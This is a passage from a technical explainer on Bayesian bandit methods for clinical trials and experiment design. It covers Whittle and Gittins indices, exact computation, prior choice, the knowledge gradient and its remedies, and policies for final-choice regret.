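After the second patient, both treatments have an estimated success rate of 50%. The third patient gets the standard treatment because nobody has tried it yet, so there is more to learn from it.

The theorem requires that the hospital use one treatment at a time and that nothing change about the others. The second condition fails if two drugs are chemically similar, because a result for one then changes the belief about the other. The theorem also requires an endless trial with a constant discount rate. Lattimore notes that every proof depends on this, so the theorem doesn't cover a trial that ends after 148 patients.

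### The Whittle index for a trial that ends

When a trial has a fixed end, the value of testing a treatment depends on how many patients are left. Villar and colleagues therefore add the number of remaining patients to each treatment's state. But then every treatment's state changes after each patient, even if the patient didn't receive that treatment. Mathematicians call such a problem "restless", and the Gittins theorem doesn't apply to it.

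In 1988, Peter Whittle proposed an index for restless problems. For a trial with a fixed end, the Whittle index has the same formula as the Gittins index, except that the hospital must stop using the treatment by the time the patients run out. Lattimore calls this version the finite-horizon Gittins index.

The table uses values from Villar and colleagues to compare a little-tested treatment with a better-tested one that looks more successful. The first row shows the Gittins index with d = 0.99, and the others show Whittle indices without discounting.

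| Patients left | Beta(2,3), mean 0.40 | Beta(6,6), mean 0.50 | Next patient gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed end | 0.673 | 0.650 | Less-tested treatment |
| 80 | 0.655 | 0.638 | Less-tested treatment |
| 40 | 0.6067 | 0.6075 | Better-tested treatment |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.500 | Better-tested treatment |

For the last patient, the index is simply the treatment's estimated success rate.

When outcomes are normally distributed, the Whittle index has a similar form to a UCB index. Lattimore shows that it equals the estimated value plus √(2σ² ln β), where σ² is the variance of the belief. For long horizons, β grows a little more slowly than the number of patients left. If the outcomes have a variance of 1 and the prior contains almost no information, σ² is close to 1/n after n patients have received the treatment, and the bonus is roughly √(2 ln β / n). UCB1's bonus has the same form, but with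 the total number of patients treated so far in place of β.

Choosing the highest Whittle index isn't always optimal. The two-patient example shows this if the 55% estimate for the standard treatment is uncertain, with a Beta(11,9) belief. The standard treatment's index is then 0.558, slightly above the new treatment's 0.556, so the index rule gives the first patient the standard treatment. But the expected number of successes is still 1.108 if the hospital tries the new treatment first and 1.100 if it starts with the standard treatment.

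The standard treatment's index is too high because it includes a value for learning more about that treatment, even though the information would be useless here. One more result would move the estimate to 0.571 or 0.524. Both are above the new treatment's 0.500, so the second patient would get the standard treatment either way.

The mistake reduces the expected number of successes by less than 0.01. Lattimore gives a similar two-patient example with normal outcomes, but reports that the index rule and the optimal policy behave almost identically in simulations of short trials with two treatments.

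### How the optimal policy behaves

Nobody has found a general formula for the optimal policy, but mathematicians have proved some of its properties. Jacko cites a 1972 theorem by Donald Berry that if a treatment is optimal for one patient and succeeds, it is also optimal for the next. After a failure, the policy may switch or stay, depending on how far ahead the treatment is.

Berry also conjectured that when many patients remain, the policy should use the treatment with fewer failures so far, regardless of the number of successes. In 1981 Frank Kelly proved a closely related result, that as d approaches 1, the Gittins rule becomes to choose the treatment with the fewest failures and break ties in favour of the one with the most successes. This keeps the number of failures on each treatment about equal, so a better treatment gets more patients.

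With 80 patients left, the fewest-failures rule is only approximate. A treatment with five successes and one failure has an index of 0.877, higher than the 0.856 of an untried treatment, which has no failures. Kelly described the optimal policy for discounted rewards as first following the rule, then gradually departing from it, and finally settling on one treatment.

When one treatment's success rate is known, that rate strongly affects how soon the optimal policy stops using the other treatment. Suppose the new treatment starts with a Beta(1,1) prior and fails for its first two patients, leaving 80 still to treat. Its index is then 0.546. If the standard treatment is known to work for 55% of patients, the optimal policy never uses the new one again. But if the standard treatment works for only 30%, the new one is still worth trying after five failures in a row, because its index with 80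 patients left is 0.325.

### What a computer can solve

Villar's slides quote the medical statistician Peter Armitage, who wrote in 1985 that computing the best policy was "prohibitive except for trivially small horizons". That was true in the early days. Jacko's survey lists a 1964 calculation for 25 patients on a computer with 54 kilobytes of memory.

The reported limit on the number of patients then rose surprisingly slowly. Berry solved the problem for 100 patients in 1978, and most later papers put the limit for an ordinary computer at 180 to 240. A 2017 paper co-authored by Jacko estimated that solving it for 3,500 patients would require the world's most powerful supercomputer, with 1.3 petabytes of memory.

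Two years later, Jacko solved the two-treatment problem for 4,440 patients on a desktop with 32 gigabytes of memory. The method in *BinaryBandit* (Jacko, 2019) mostly saves memory. For 999 patients, the simplest way of storing the values would take 7.1 petabytes. The successes and failures must add up to the number of patients treated, so one of the five numbers in the state is redundant, and dropping it reduces the requirement to 7.3 terabytes. Storing only combinations that can occur reduces it to 312 gigabytes. The program also needs the values for only one stage at a time and can overwrite those for later stages, which reduces the requirement to 1.2 gigabytes.

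As Jacko acknowledges, a 1962 paper had already shown how to do the calculation with half as many stored values. The barrier since then seems to have been programming more than mathematics.

His program finds the first decision and the expected number of successes in about 0.06 seconds for a trial of 120 patients, 0.27 seconds for 180, a few minutes for 1,000, and a few days for 4,000. Storing the entire policy requires more memory, which limits the same computer to 1,440 patients. But a hospital doesn't need to store it, because it can rerun the calculation before each patient, using the results so far.

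The Gittins index has no such speed advantage with only two treatments. Jacko points out that programs have to approximate it, usually by cutting off the infinite horizon and discounting more heavily than the problem requires. He recommends indices over backward recursion mainly for trials of about 1,000 patients or more, and for problems with more than two treatments.

Each treatment adds two numbers to the state, its counts of successes and failures. The table applies Jacko's way of storing values to a trial of 148 patients, at eight bytes per value.

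| Treatments | Possible combinations of results | Memory for one stage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 million | 4.5 megabytes |
| 3 | 17 billion | 5.2 gigabytes |
| 4 | 7.2 trillion | 3 terabytes |

Three treatments would therefore fit on a good desktop, but four would not. Ten treatments give about 4 × 10²⁵ combinations, far too many for any computer. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the number of belief states for n treatments and h patients grows as h²ⁿ, and concludes that the exact calculation is intractable. That is too pessimistic for two treatments and 148 patients, but it is right for an advertiser, because a million impressions of two advertisements could produce about 4 × 10²² combinations of results.

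Outcomes such as blood pressure cause a different problem. The average of several blood pressure readings can take any value within a range, so a computer can't list every possible belief and has to approximate them with a grid of values. Villar and Jacko warn that backward recursion often quickly becomes infeasible for outcomes other than success or failure.

Index rules still work in some of these cases. With normal outcomes, adding ten points to a treatment's estimate adds exactly ten points to its index, so the program can calculate the bonus once and use it for every estimate. Lattimore used this shortcut to compute indices for trials of around 10,000 patients.

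*Continuous-in-time Limit for Bayesian Bandits* (Zhu, Izzo and Ying, 2022) replaces the sequence of separate decisions with a differential equation. Solving the equation gives an approximately optimal policy, and the computing time doesn't increase with the horizon. The approximation is most useful for long runs of tests, and a two-treatment trial of 148 patients doesn't need it.

Delayed outcomes matter more in medicine. The state then has to include how many patients on each treatment don't have results yet. With two treatments, this can make the problem as large as one with three treatments and immediate results. Pilarski, Pilarski and Varró (2022) study the optimal policy for this case in *Delayed Reward Bernoulli Bandits*. If the best treatment also depends on a patient's characteristics, such as age or genetic markers, *Reinforcement Learning* describes the general problem as provably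 intractable.

### Best on average, for a given prior

A Bayes-optimal policy has the best average result over all the success rates that the prior allows, but another policy may do better at the true one. Suppose, in the two-patient example, that the new treatment's true success rate is θ. Compared with giving both patients the standard treatment, trying the new one first changes the expected number of successes by

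(θ − 0.55) × (1 + θ).

The 1 is for the first patient, who always gets the new treatment, and the θ is for the second, who gets it only if the first does well. The change is negative whenever θ is below 0.55, which has a 55% chance under the Beta(1,1) prior, so the Bayes-optimal policy is more likely than not to be the worse choice. It does better on average because it can gain up to 0.90 of a success and lose at most 0.55.

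Jacko calls it a myth that the Bayes-optimal policy is always best. In his calculations, the knowledge gradient, which looks only one test ahead, did better than the Bayes-optimal policy when the true success rates were 10% and 30%. He also points out that a doctor may not care about a simple average over every possible pair of success rates, since some pairs are much more plausible than others.

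The choice of prior can change the decision even when the estimated success rate stays the same. Suppose the new treatment has a Beta(10,10) prior, which also has a mean of 50%. A success would raise the estimate only to 52.4%, which is still below the standard treatment's 55%. With two patients, the second would get the standard treatment whatever the first result, so the new treatment isn't worth trying.

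Priors meant to contain little information can also lead to different choices. Villar and Jacko mention Beta(0.5,0.5) as an alternative to Beta(1,1). With two patients to treat and a standard treatment that works for 57% of patients, Beta(0.5,0.5) favours trying the new treatment, while Beta(1,1) favours the standard one.

The hospital can use any earlier evidence to set the prior. Jacko gives formulas for the Beta distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. For example, if a pilot study suggests a success rate of 40% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the prior is Beta(9.2, 13.8).

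A prior that is too pessimistic can prevent the hospital from ever discovering its mistake. Suppose the new treatment works for 90% of patients but has a Beta(1,3) prior, with a mean of 25%. With 80 patients left and a standard treatment that works for 55%, the optimal policy never tries the new treatment, and the hospital loses an expected 28 successes. Lattimore contrasts this with ordinary prediction, where new data soon correct a bad prior. Here, the hospital gets no data on the new treatment unless the policy tries it.

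He proves that for two treatments with normal outcomes, the Bayes-optimal policy's regret eventually grows only logarithmically, whatever the true averages are, unless the prior treats one of them as certain. The result holds only in the limit of very long runs, so we can't use it to work out how much a bad prior would increase regret in a trial of 148 patients.

The hospital can check this because backward recursion can also calculate how well a fixed policy performs at any pair of true success rates. Jacko prefers this method to simulation because the answer is exact. For two treatments and 148 patients, the calculation is fast enough for the hospital to compare policies based on several priors before enrolling anyone.

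## How does the knowledge gradient choose the next test?

The knowledge gradient treats the next test as the last one and picks the test whose result should most improve the choice that follows. Because it looks only one test ahead, it still works with ten treatments or thousands of compounds. Backward recursion can find the best policy for two treatments and 148 patients, but not for these larger problems.

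An arm's knowledge gradient, written ν, is the expected rise in the highest estimate after one more test of that arm:

ν = (expected highest estimate after the test) − (highest estimate now).

In the two-patient example, the choice is between an untried treatment and a standard one known to work for 55% of patients. After one test of the new treatment, the highest estimated success rate will be 66.7% if the test succeeds and 55% if it fails, which averages 60.8%. The new treatment's knowledge gradient is the increase over the current 55%, or 0.058. The standard treatment's is zero because its success rate is already known.

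The statisticians Gupta and Miescke proposed the rule in the 1990s, according to *On the Identification and Mitigation of Weaknesses in the Knowledge Gradient Policy* (Edwards, Fearnhead and Glazebrook, 2016). Peter Frazier, then a doctoral student of Powell's, named it and developed its theory.

### The formula for normal outcomes

Suppose an arm's outcomes are normally distributed around its true average with standard deviation w, the noise. The belief about that average is also normal, with standard deviation s. After a test, Bayes' rule moves the estimate part of the way towards the result:

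new estimate = old estimate + s²/(s² + w²) × (result − old estimate).

Before the test, the result is uncertain for two reasons: nobody knows the arm's true average, and there is noise. Its standard deviation around the old estimate is √(s² + w²). Multiplying this by the fraction in the updating formula gives the standard deviation of the change in the estimate:

σ̃ = s² / √(s² + w²).

Now let d be the gap between this arm's estimate and the best estimate among the other arms. If the arm is behind, a test helps only when it raises the estimate by more than d. Write the change as σ̃Z, where Z is a standard normal variable. The gain is σ̃Z − d when that is positive and zero otherwise. Averaging over Z gives

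ν = σ̃ f(ζ), with ζ = −d/σ̃ and f(z) = zΦ(z) + φ(z).

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The absolute value of ζ is the number of standard deviations the estimate must move to change the choice. The function f falls quickly as that number grows, from 0.399 at zero to 0.083 at −1, 0.008 at −2 and 0.0004 at −3.

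The same formula applies to the leading arm. Testing that arm helps if its estimate falls by more than d, because the experimenter can then switch to the runner-up.

Suppose arm A has an estimate of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, arm B has an estimate of 9 with a standard deviation of 4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 10 | 9 |
| s | 1 | 4 |
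| σ̃ | 0.243 | 2.83 |
| ζ | −4.12 | −0.354 |
| f(ζ) | 0.000004 | 0.247 |
| ν | 0.000001 | 0.70 |

The policy tests B, although B's estimate of 9 is lower than A's estimate of 10. B's new estimate will be halfway between 9 and the result, so any result above 11 puts B ahead. The chance of this is 36%, and when it happens, B's estimate exceeds 10 by an average of 1.93. The expected gain from testing B is the product of the two, 0.70. A single test of A moves its estimate only a seventeenth of the way towards the result, so A would fall behind B only if the result were below −7, and the chance of that is about one in 50,000.

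The knowledge gradient has no coefficient to tune, as Powell often points out, but the standard deviations in the prior affect its choices much as a coefficient would. If the experimenter had given B a standard deviation of 2 instead of 4, B's knowledge gradient would be 0.06 instead of 0.70.

Expected improvement, a closely related policy, scores an arm by the average amount by which its true value might exceed the current best estimate. Replacing σ̃ with s in the formula gives this score, which is 1.15 for B. The leader, A, scores 0.40, because its true value may well be above 10. Reyes and Powell explain that expected improvement was designed for experiments with little or no noise, where a single test reveals an arm's true value. With noisy tests, it overstates how much one result can reveal, and B would still score 1.15 if the noise in this example were ten times as large.

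### Correlated beliefs

So far, a test of one arm has changed only the belief about that arm. With correlated beliefs, one result updates every similar arm. Let C_ij be the covariance between the beliefs about arms i and j, which is their correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. If a test of arm x gives the result y, then for every arm i

new estimate of i = old estimate of i + C_ix / (C_xx + w²) × (y − old estimate of x),

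and each covariance C_ij falls by C_ix C_jx / (C_xx + w²).

Suppose the example also includes a compound C, which is chemically similar to B (a correlation of 0.8) but has an estimate of only 5 and a standard deviation of 4. If a test of C gives 9, which is 4 more than expected, C's estimate rises to 7. B's estimate rises from 9 to 10.6, which puts it ahead of A even though B itself was not tested.

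If C were unrelated to B, testing C once would be worth 0.04, since C is unlikely to become the leader. With the correlation, the test is worth 0.49, nearly all of it because C's result also changes the estimate of B. A chemist might reasonably test C first if B were much harder to make.

Reyes and Powell rely on this kind of learning to search 100,000 compounds for a cancer drug with 40 or 50 tests. The compounds share a base molecule with several sites, and chemists can attach one of several substituents (atoms or small pieces of molecule) at each site. The researchers use a linear model with a few dozen parameters instead of keeping a separate belief about every compound.

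In an imaginary case with five sites and ten possible substituents for each, there are 100,000 compounds. But if each substituent adds a fixed amount to a compound's effect, there are only 50 amounts to learn. Testing one compound gives information about five of those amounts, and therefore about the roughly 41,000 compounds that have at least one of the same substituents at the same site. If the chemists are equally unsure about all 50 amounts, two compounds that share four of their five substituents have a correlation of 0.8, like B and C. The computer needs a 50-by-50 table of covariances instead of one with ten billion entries.

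Powell and Ryzhov report in their textbook, also called *Optimal Learning*, that a linear model made it possible to search 87,000 drug combinations with a few hundred experiments. That is still several times the budget Reyes and Powell describe. The method also relies on the model being roughly right. If two substituents work well separately but badly together, a linear model will overestimate every compound that contains both until tests of such compounds correct it.

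Powell writes in *The Knowledge Gradient* that the knowledge gradient appears to be the first policy to explicitly account for correlations between beliefs about different arms. The 2009 paper that introduced the correlated version won a 2025 "Test of Time" award from INFORMS, the American operations research society. But other policies can use the same beliefs. Interval estimation, for instance, can take its estimates and standard deviations from a correlated model. Much of the knowledge gradient's advantage over UCB1 in the drug search therefore comes from the belief model rather than the rule for choosing tests.

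### The field version

In the field, the next patient's outcome matters as well as what it teaches. If R patients will follow the next one, all of them can benefit from a better choice. The field version of the policy therefore uses the arm with the highest value of

estimate + R × ν.

*The Knowledge Gradient Algorithm for a General Class of Online Learning Problems* (Ryzhov, Powell and Frazier, 2012) derived this version for normally distributed outcomes. For an endless trial with a discount factor of 0.99, R becomes 0.99/0.01, or 99.

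In the two-patient example, one patient follows the first, so R = 1. The new treatment scores 0.5 + 1 × 0.058 = 0.558 and the standard one scores 0.55, so the first patient gets the new treatment. With only one patient, R would be 0 and the standard treatment would be chosen. Both choices match the Bayes-optimal policy.

With three patients, the field version still makes the right first choice but slightly undervalues it. It estimates 1.717 expected successes, while the true value under the optimal policy is 1.725. The estimate is lower because it accounts for learning from the first patient but not from the second.

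Unlike UCB1's bonus, the bonus R × ν shrinks to zero as the remaining trials run out. In the earlier example, arm B scores 10.4 when two trials will follow the next one, so the policy chooses B. When only one will follow, B scores 9.7 and the policy chooses A.

Whether the field version makes good use of correlations is less clear. Ryzhov and his co-authors report that it outperformed many other policies when arms were correlated. Edwards and colleagues then compared two versions on ten correlated arms. The version that used correlations only to update beliefs did clearly better, and ran much faster, than the one that also used them to choose the next test. Every policy did much worse when it ignored correlations entirely.

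Edwards and colleagues could not explain why the full version lost, and they note that it had done better in earlier experiments where only the final choice counted. Their comparison also used only ten arms, and choosing a test for what it reveals about other compounds should matter more in a search through thousands of them.

### What is proved

With one test left, the knowledge gradient is optimal by definition. In *Online Supplement to “The Knowledge-Gradient Policy for Correlated Normal Beliefs”*, Frazier, Powell and Dayanik also prove that the gap between it and the optimal policy shrinks to zero as the number of tests grows, when outcomes are normal and only the final choice after the test phase counts. The knowledge gradient is therefore sure to find the best arm eventually. Yang, Gao and Ho (2023), in *Improving the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm*, call this a relatively weak result,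 since testing every arm equally often has the same property.

In a test phase with two arms, normal outcomes and independent beliefs, the knowledge gradient is optimal for any number of tests. The gap d is the same whichever arm the experimenter tests, so the policy picks the arm with the larger σ̃. That test removes the most variance from the estimated difference between the arms. Each further test of the same arm removes less variance than the one before, so taking the largest reduction every time also gives the largest total reduction. If the two arms start with identical beliefs and equal noise, the policy alternates between them, much like a conventional trial with equal groups.

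With more arms and a limited budget, the policy can do worse than the best possible one, but its loss is bounded. A single test raises the expected highest estimate by at most 0.4σ̃, which happens when the gap is zero. Adding up this limit over every test after the first gives the most the policy could lose by looking only one test ahead.

That bound can be as uninformative as UCB1's guarantee. For ten tests of A and B in the original example, the bound is about 3.7, but learning the true averages of both arms would be worth only 1.2. The actual loss is zero because there are just two arms.

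Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, prove another bound on the knowledge gradient's performance. They assume that tests have diminishing returns, so a test never adds more than it would have added earlier. Li and Gao (2022), in *On the Finite-Time Performance of the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm*, object that some problems violate this assumption. They add that the bound is a fraction of the optimal policy's performance, and nobody knows that performance in a real problem.

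### When one test looks worthless

Very noisy tests can violate the assumption of diminishing returns. If the beliefs about A and B stay as before but the standard deviation of the noise rises from 4 to 40, one test of B moves its estimate only 1% of the way towards the result. Only a result above 110 would then put B ahead of A. The table shows the value of committing to several tests of B and choosing an arm afterwards.

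| Tests of B | Value of all the tests | Value per test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 0.270 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 0.506 | 0.010 |

Ten tests are worth about 180 times as much as one. As the number of tests grows, their value rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, forming an S-curve. Powell writes that he and Frazier discovered this effect in work published in 2010, and that it occurs whenever experiments are very noisy.

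In the field, the S-curve can stop the policy from testing a promising arm. Suppose there are 100 trials left. B scores 9 + 99 × 0.0008, or about 9.08, so the policy uses A. Results from A hardly change its estimate, so the policy will probably use A every time. It would be better to test B ten times and then use whichever arm looks better for the other 90. The tests would lose an expected 10 units, and the improved choice would gain 12.4.

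The problem is worse when each outcome is either success or failure, because a single result can change an estimate only by a limited amount. In the earlier example, the estimate for the new treatment, with its Beta(10,10) belief, would still be below the standard treatment's 55% after one success. The new treatment's knowledge gradient is exactly zero, so the hospital never tries it, no matter how many patients are waiting.

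That decision is right for two patients, but with a million it is a serious mistake because there is a 33% chance that the new treatment is better. Knowing its true success rate would add about 23,000 successes on average, and the hospital could gain nearly all of these by testing the treatment on a few thousand people.

Noise also affects how many arms are worth testing. If there are ten separate arms like B, each with noise of 40, and a budget of ten tests, testing each arm once is worth at most 0.008 in total, while testing a single arm ten times is worth 0.138. So it is better to ignore nine of the arms, even though they are as promising as the tenth.

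Powell and Ryzhov's textbook describes a remedy called KG(*). For each arm, it finds the number of tests with the highest average value per test and uses that average in place of ν. For B, the best number is 13, with an average of 0.014. Putting this average into the field formula with 100 trials left gives B a score of 10.4, so the policy tests it. KG(*) is still an approximation because it assumes all 13 tests will take place even if the early results are poor.

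This matters more in medicine than in many laboratories. When a treatment works for about half of patients, the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5, while the true success rates of two treatments may differ by 0.2 or less. One patient's outcome is therefore weak evidence about which treatment is better.

### Dominated arms

Edwards and colleagues found that, in an endless trial with discounting, the knowledge gradient also sometimes selects a dominated arm, which the Gittins index never does. An arm is dominated if some other arm has both a higher estimate and less data behind it. That other arm is the better choice for the next patient, and testing it would also provide more information.

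In a case that uses beliefs from their proof, treatments X and Y start with Beta(1,1) priors. X has failed for its only patient, and Y has failed for both of its patients. After the next patient, 20 more will follow.

| Patients to follow | Treatment | Successes so far | Estimate | ν | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | X | 0 of 1 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 20 | Y | 0 of 2 | 0.250 | 0.017 | 0.583 |
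| 19 | X | 0 of 1 | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.967 |
| 19 | Y | 1 of 3 | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 |

The policy gives the next patient Y, the treatment with the worse record. If Y works, the policy switches to X. Berry proved that the optimal policy instead stays with a treatment after a success.

This happens because the formula gives a test value only if the result could change which arm leads. X is ahead, so a success would keep it ahead and a failure would only bring it level with Y. Testing X therefore has no value under the formula, while testing Y does, because a success would put Y ahead. But learning that X works well would also be useful, because it would give the hospital a good reason to keep using X.

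Edwards and colleagues propose three remedies:

- Non-dominated KG rules out dominated arms and otherwise follows the usual scores.
- Positive KG values a test of the leader by how far it might raise the leader's estimate, instead of how far it might lower it. In the example, X's ν becomes 0.028, compared with 0.017 for Y, so the next patient gets X.
- KG-index calculates an approximate Whittle index for each arm separately, on the assumption that one more result will settle whether to keep using it.

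KG-index gives the exact index, 5/9, for an untried treatment with two patients left. With three, it gives 0.583, close to the true 0.591. But the approximation gets worse with longer horizons. For a treatment that has failed twice and has 80 patients left, it gives 0.393, while the true index is 0.546. KG-index also doesn't solve the S-curve problem, because the index can never exceed the estimate after one more success. For the Beta(10,10) treatment, that limit is 52.4%, so a hospital using KG-index would also never try it against a standard treatment that works for 55%.

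In simulations, the original policy's losses grew as success rates fell. With priors that made low rates likely, it eventually earned less than a policy that always used the arm with the highest estimate and never explored deliberately. All three remedies did better. Edwards and colleagues conclude that the original policy is unlikely to suit direct mail or web advertising, where few people respond. The same concern applies to a disease for which most treatments fail.

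When outcomes are normal, the knowledge gradient never picks a dominated arm, because an extreme result can always change which arm has the highest estimate, and estimates are as likely to rise as to fall. Most of the early research used normal outcomes, which may be why the policy's tendency to pick dominated arms in other settings took so long to attract attention.

### Faster convergence

Even with normally distributed outcomes, the knowledge gradient tests the leading arm too little if there are more than two arms. Li and Gao found that in a long test phase with equally noisy arms, it tests the runner-up as often as the best arm, and the others in inverse proportion to how far they fall short of the best.

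Yang and colleagues give an example with ten equally noisy arms, nine with a true average of 1 and one with a true average of 2. In the long run, the knowledge gradient gives each arm 10% of the tests, the same as an equal split. Their formula gives the best arm 25% and the others about 8% each, because a better estimate of the best arm improves its comparisons with all nine others. The chance of choosing the wrong arm falls exponentially under both allocations, but in the long run the formula's allocation needs about 20% fewer tests to reach the same low chance of error.

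Li and Gao also confirm that the test-phase version isn't suitable for the field. In this example, 90% of its tests go to worse arms however long it runs, so its cumulative regret grows in proportion to the number of tests.

Yang and colleagues' improved knowledge gradient, or iKG, also looks one test ahead, but it aims to increase the probability of choosing the best arm instead of the expected value of the chosen arm. For each arm other than the leader, it computes an approximate probability that the arm is really better:

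exp(−d² / 2(s² + s_L²)),

where d is the arm's distance behind the leader, and s and s_L are the standard deviations of the beliefs about the arm and the leader. The policy then picks the test that should most reduce the sum of these probabilities. A test of the leader reduces every term at once, so iKG tests it more often. They prove that its probability of error falls at the fastest possible rate in the long run.

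They also ran simulations. One used data on secukinumab, a rheumatoid arthritis drug, to compare four doses and a placebo. Another used ten arms with made-up averages. The table shows how often each policy chose the wrong arm.

| Problem | Tests | Equal split | Expected improvement | Knowledge gradient | iKG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 1,200 | 35% | 46% | 40% | 29% |
| Drug doses | 13,000 | 5% | 21% | 3% | 1% |
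| Ten arms | 400 | 25% | 28% | 14% | 9% |
| Ten arms | 1,000 | 13% | 22% | 3% | 1% |

With 1,200 tests of the drug doses, the original knowledge gradient did no better than splitting the tests equally among the doses. Each result comes from only 100 simulated runs, so a difference of five percentage points could easily be due to chance. But iKG had the lowest error rate in all 14 comparisons that Yang and colleagues report for this task, which is much less likely to be due to chance.

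The two versions also weigh mistakes differently. iKG treats choosing a dose that is almost as good as the best as no better than choosing the placebo. The original policy treats a mistake as worse the further the chosen dose falls short of the best one, which is usually what a doctor wants. Even the smallest of these simulations used 400 tests, while the cancer-drug search allowed at most 50, so the simulations don't show which version would do better with that few.

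## What changes when only the final choice counts, or when each test has a price?

The best next test depends on what the testing is for. In the knowledge-gradient example, arm A has the higher estimate, but arm B's estimate is much less certain. Suppose there is time for at most one test.

| What counts | Comparison | Best decision |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome of the test itself | A should give 10, B should give 9 | Test A |
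| The arm chosen afterwards | Testing B improves the choice by 0.70, testing A by almost nothing | Test B |
| The benefit to 20 later users, minus a price of 35 for the test | 20 × 0.70 = 14, which is less than 35 | Test neither and adopt A |

With more than 50 later users, the test of B would be worth its price.

The same differences appear over a whole trial. If the hospital wants as many successes as possible among its 148 patients, it should give most of them whichever treatment is ahead. If only the final choice counts, it should keep the groups nearly equal. With success rates of 50% and 30%, groups of 77 and 71 would give the most precise estimate of the difference. If each patient in the trial has a price, the best trial size may not be 148.

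### Why low losses during testing lead to a worse final choice

*Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) studies test phases in which only the final choice counts, such as when a cosmetics company compares formulas for a skin cream.

Their main theorem shows that, in the long run, a policy can't keep both cumulative and final regret as low as possible. Suppose a policy guarantees that its cumulative regret after n tests is at most a constant times some function ε(n), whatever the arms' success rates. Now take any three or more arms with different success rates, none of them 100%. For at least one way of ordering these arms,

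final regret ≥ (Δ/2) × e^(−D × ε(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the best two arms and D is a constant that doesn't depend on n. The ordering matters because a policy such as "always recommend the first arm" is sometimes right by luck. The smaller the guaranteed cumulative regret, the larger this minimum final regret.

For UCB1, ε(n) is ln n, and e^(−D ln n) is the same as 1/n^D. Its final regret can therefore fall only polynomially, meaning like a power of n. Equal sampling does better in the long run. If the experimenter tests K arms equally often and chooses the one with the highest average, the final regret is at most the sum, over the worse arms, of

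gap × e^(−gap² × n/K),

with n/K rounded down. This falls exponentially. If final regret falls as 1/n², doubling the number of tests divides it by four. If it falls exponentially, and the first thousand tests reduce it by a factor of 100, the next thousand reduce it by another factor of 100.

The proof considers an unlucky run in which the best arm fails every time. The results are the same as they would be if that arm never worked and the second-best arm were the best. Because the policy guarantees low cumulative regret even when the arm never works, it has to stop testing the failing arm fairly soon. UCB1 does so after a number of tests proportional to ln n.

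If an arm works half the time, it fails c ln n tests in a row with probability (1/2)^(c ln n), or about 1/n^(0.69c), which shrinks only polynomially in n. The worst arm may also fail every time, and then nothing in the results distinguishes the best arm from the worst. Whichever arm the policy recommends, it will be wrong for at least one of the two ways of labelling them. Under equal sampling, each arm gets n/K tests however badly it starts, so the chance of nothing but failures shrinks exponentially in n.

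The argument needs a third arm, because abandoning a failing arm only helps if there is a better one to use. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the hospital's two treatments. The bound for equal sampling does cover them, and it is much more informative than UCB1's guarantee about cumulative regret. With 74 patients on each treatment, it limits the final regret to 0.2 × e^(−0.04 × 74), or about 0.010. The actual regret is about 0.001.

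Bubeck and colleagues also prove an upper limit on final regret for a UCB policy that recommends the arm it tested most often. This limit falls as 1/n² with a UCB coefficient of 2 and as 1/n⁴ with a coefficient of 3, so more exploration gives a better final choice. For the hospital's treatments, however, the limit for a coefficient of 2 applies only with about 3,200 patients or more.

Bubeck and colleagues write that the theorem "should be interpreted as providing an asymptotic result only", so it isn't a reason to avoid UCB policies in small trials. They say equal sampling is better with many tests, but UCB sampling is preferable with a moderate number, especially if there are many arms. Equal sampling then spreads the tests thinly, while a UCB policy soon concentrates on the better arms. With few tests, they write that "little can be said".

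Two simulations, each with 20 arms and repeated 10,000 times, compared equal sampling with UCB policies. In one of them, equal sampling was competitive up to about 80 tests. UCB policies then did better in both, and the simulations ended before equal sampling could catch up. By the time it does, the final regret is usually too small to matter. The number of tests that counts as small depends on the gaps between the arms, so an experimenter can't use 80 as a general cutoff.

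### Policies built for the final choice

Equal sampling wastes tests on arms that are clearly bad. A policy called successive rejects divides the budget into phases and drops the arm with the lowest average at the end of each phase. Sequential Halving drops half of the remaining arms each time. Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, describe it as follows:

1. Divide the budget equally among the stages. The number of stages is the number of times the arms can be halved before one is left, rounded up.
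2. In each stage, test all the remaining arms equally often.
3. Keep the half with the highest averages and go on to the next stage.

Suppose the hospital has eight treatments instead of two, one that works for 50% of patients and seven that each work for 30%. Three stages of 48 patients use 144 of the 148 patients. The last column shows the chance that the best treatment survives each stage if the hospital uses only that stage's results.

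| Stage | Treatments | Patients on each | Best treatment survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | 81% |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 88% |
| 3 | 2 | 24 | 93% |

The best treatment has a 66% chance of getting through all three stages, only slightly better than the 64% chance of finding it with an equal split of 18 patients per treatment. The first stage is the weak point, because six patients on each treatment are too few to judge it reliably, and the policy can't bring back a treatment it has dropped. Reusing results from earlier stages would help, since the last two treatments have had 42 patients each by the end.

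Optimal computing budget allocation, a method from research on computer simulation, aims directly at the best division of tests. If all arms are equally noisy, each worse arm gets tests in proportion to 1/gap², because close competitors are harder to tell apart from the best. The number of tests for the best arm is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other arms' test numbers. With three arms that trail the best by 1, 2 and 2, the best arm gets about 41% of the tests, its closest competitor 39%, and the others 10% each. The experimenter doesn't know the gaps and must keep re-estimating them. For the ten arms in Yang and colleagues' example, the formula gives the best arm 25% of the tests, the same share they recommend.

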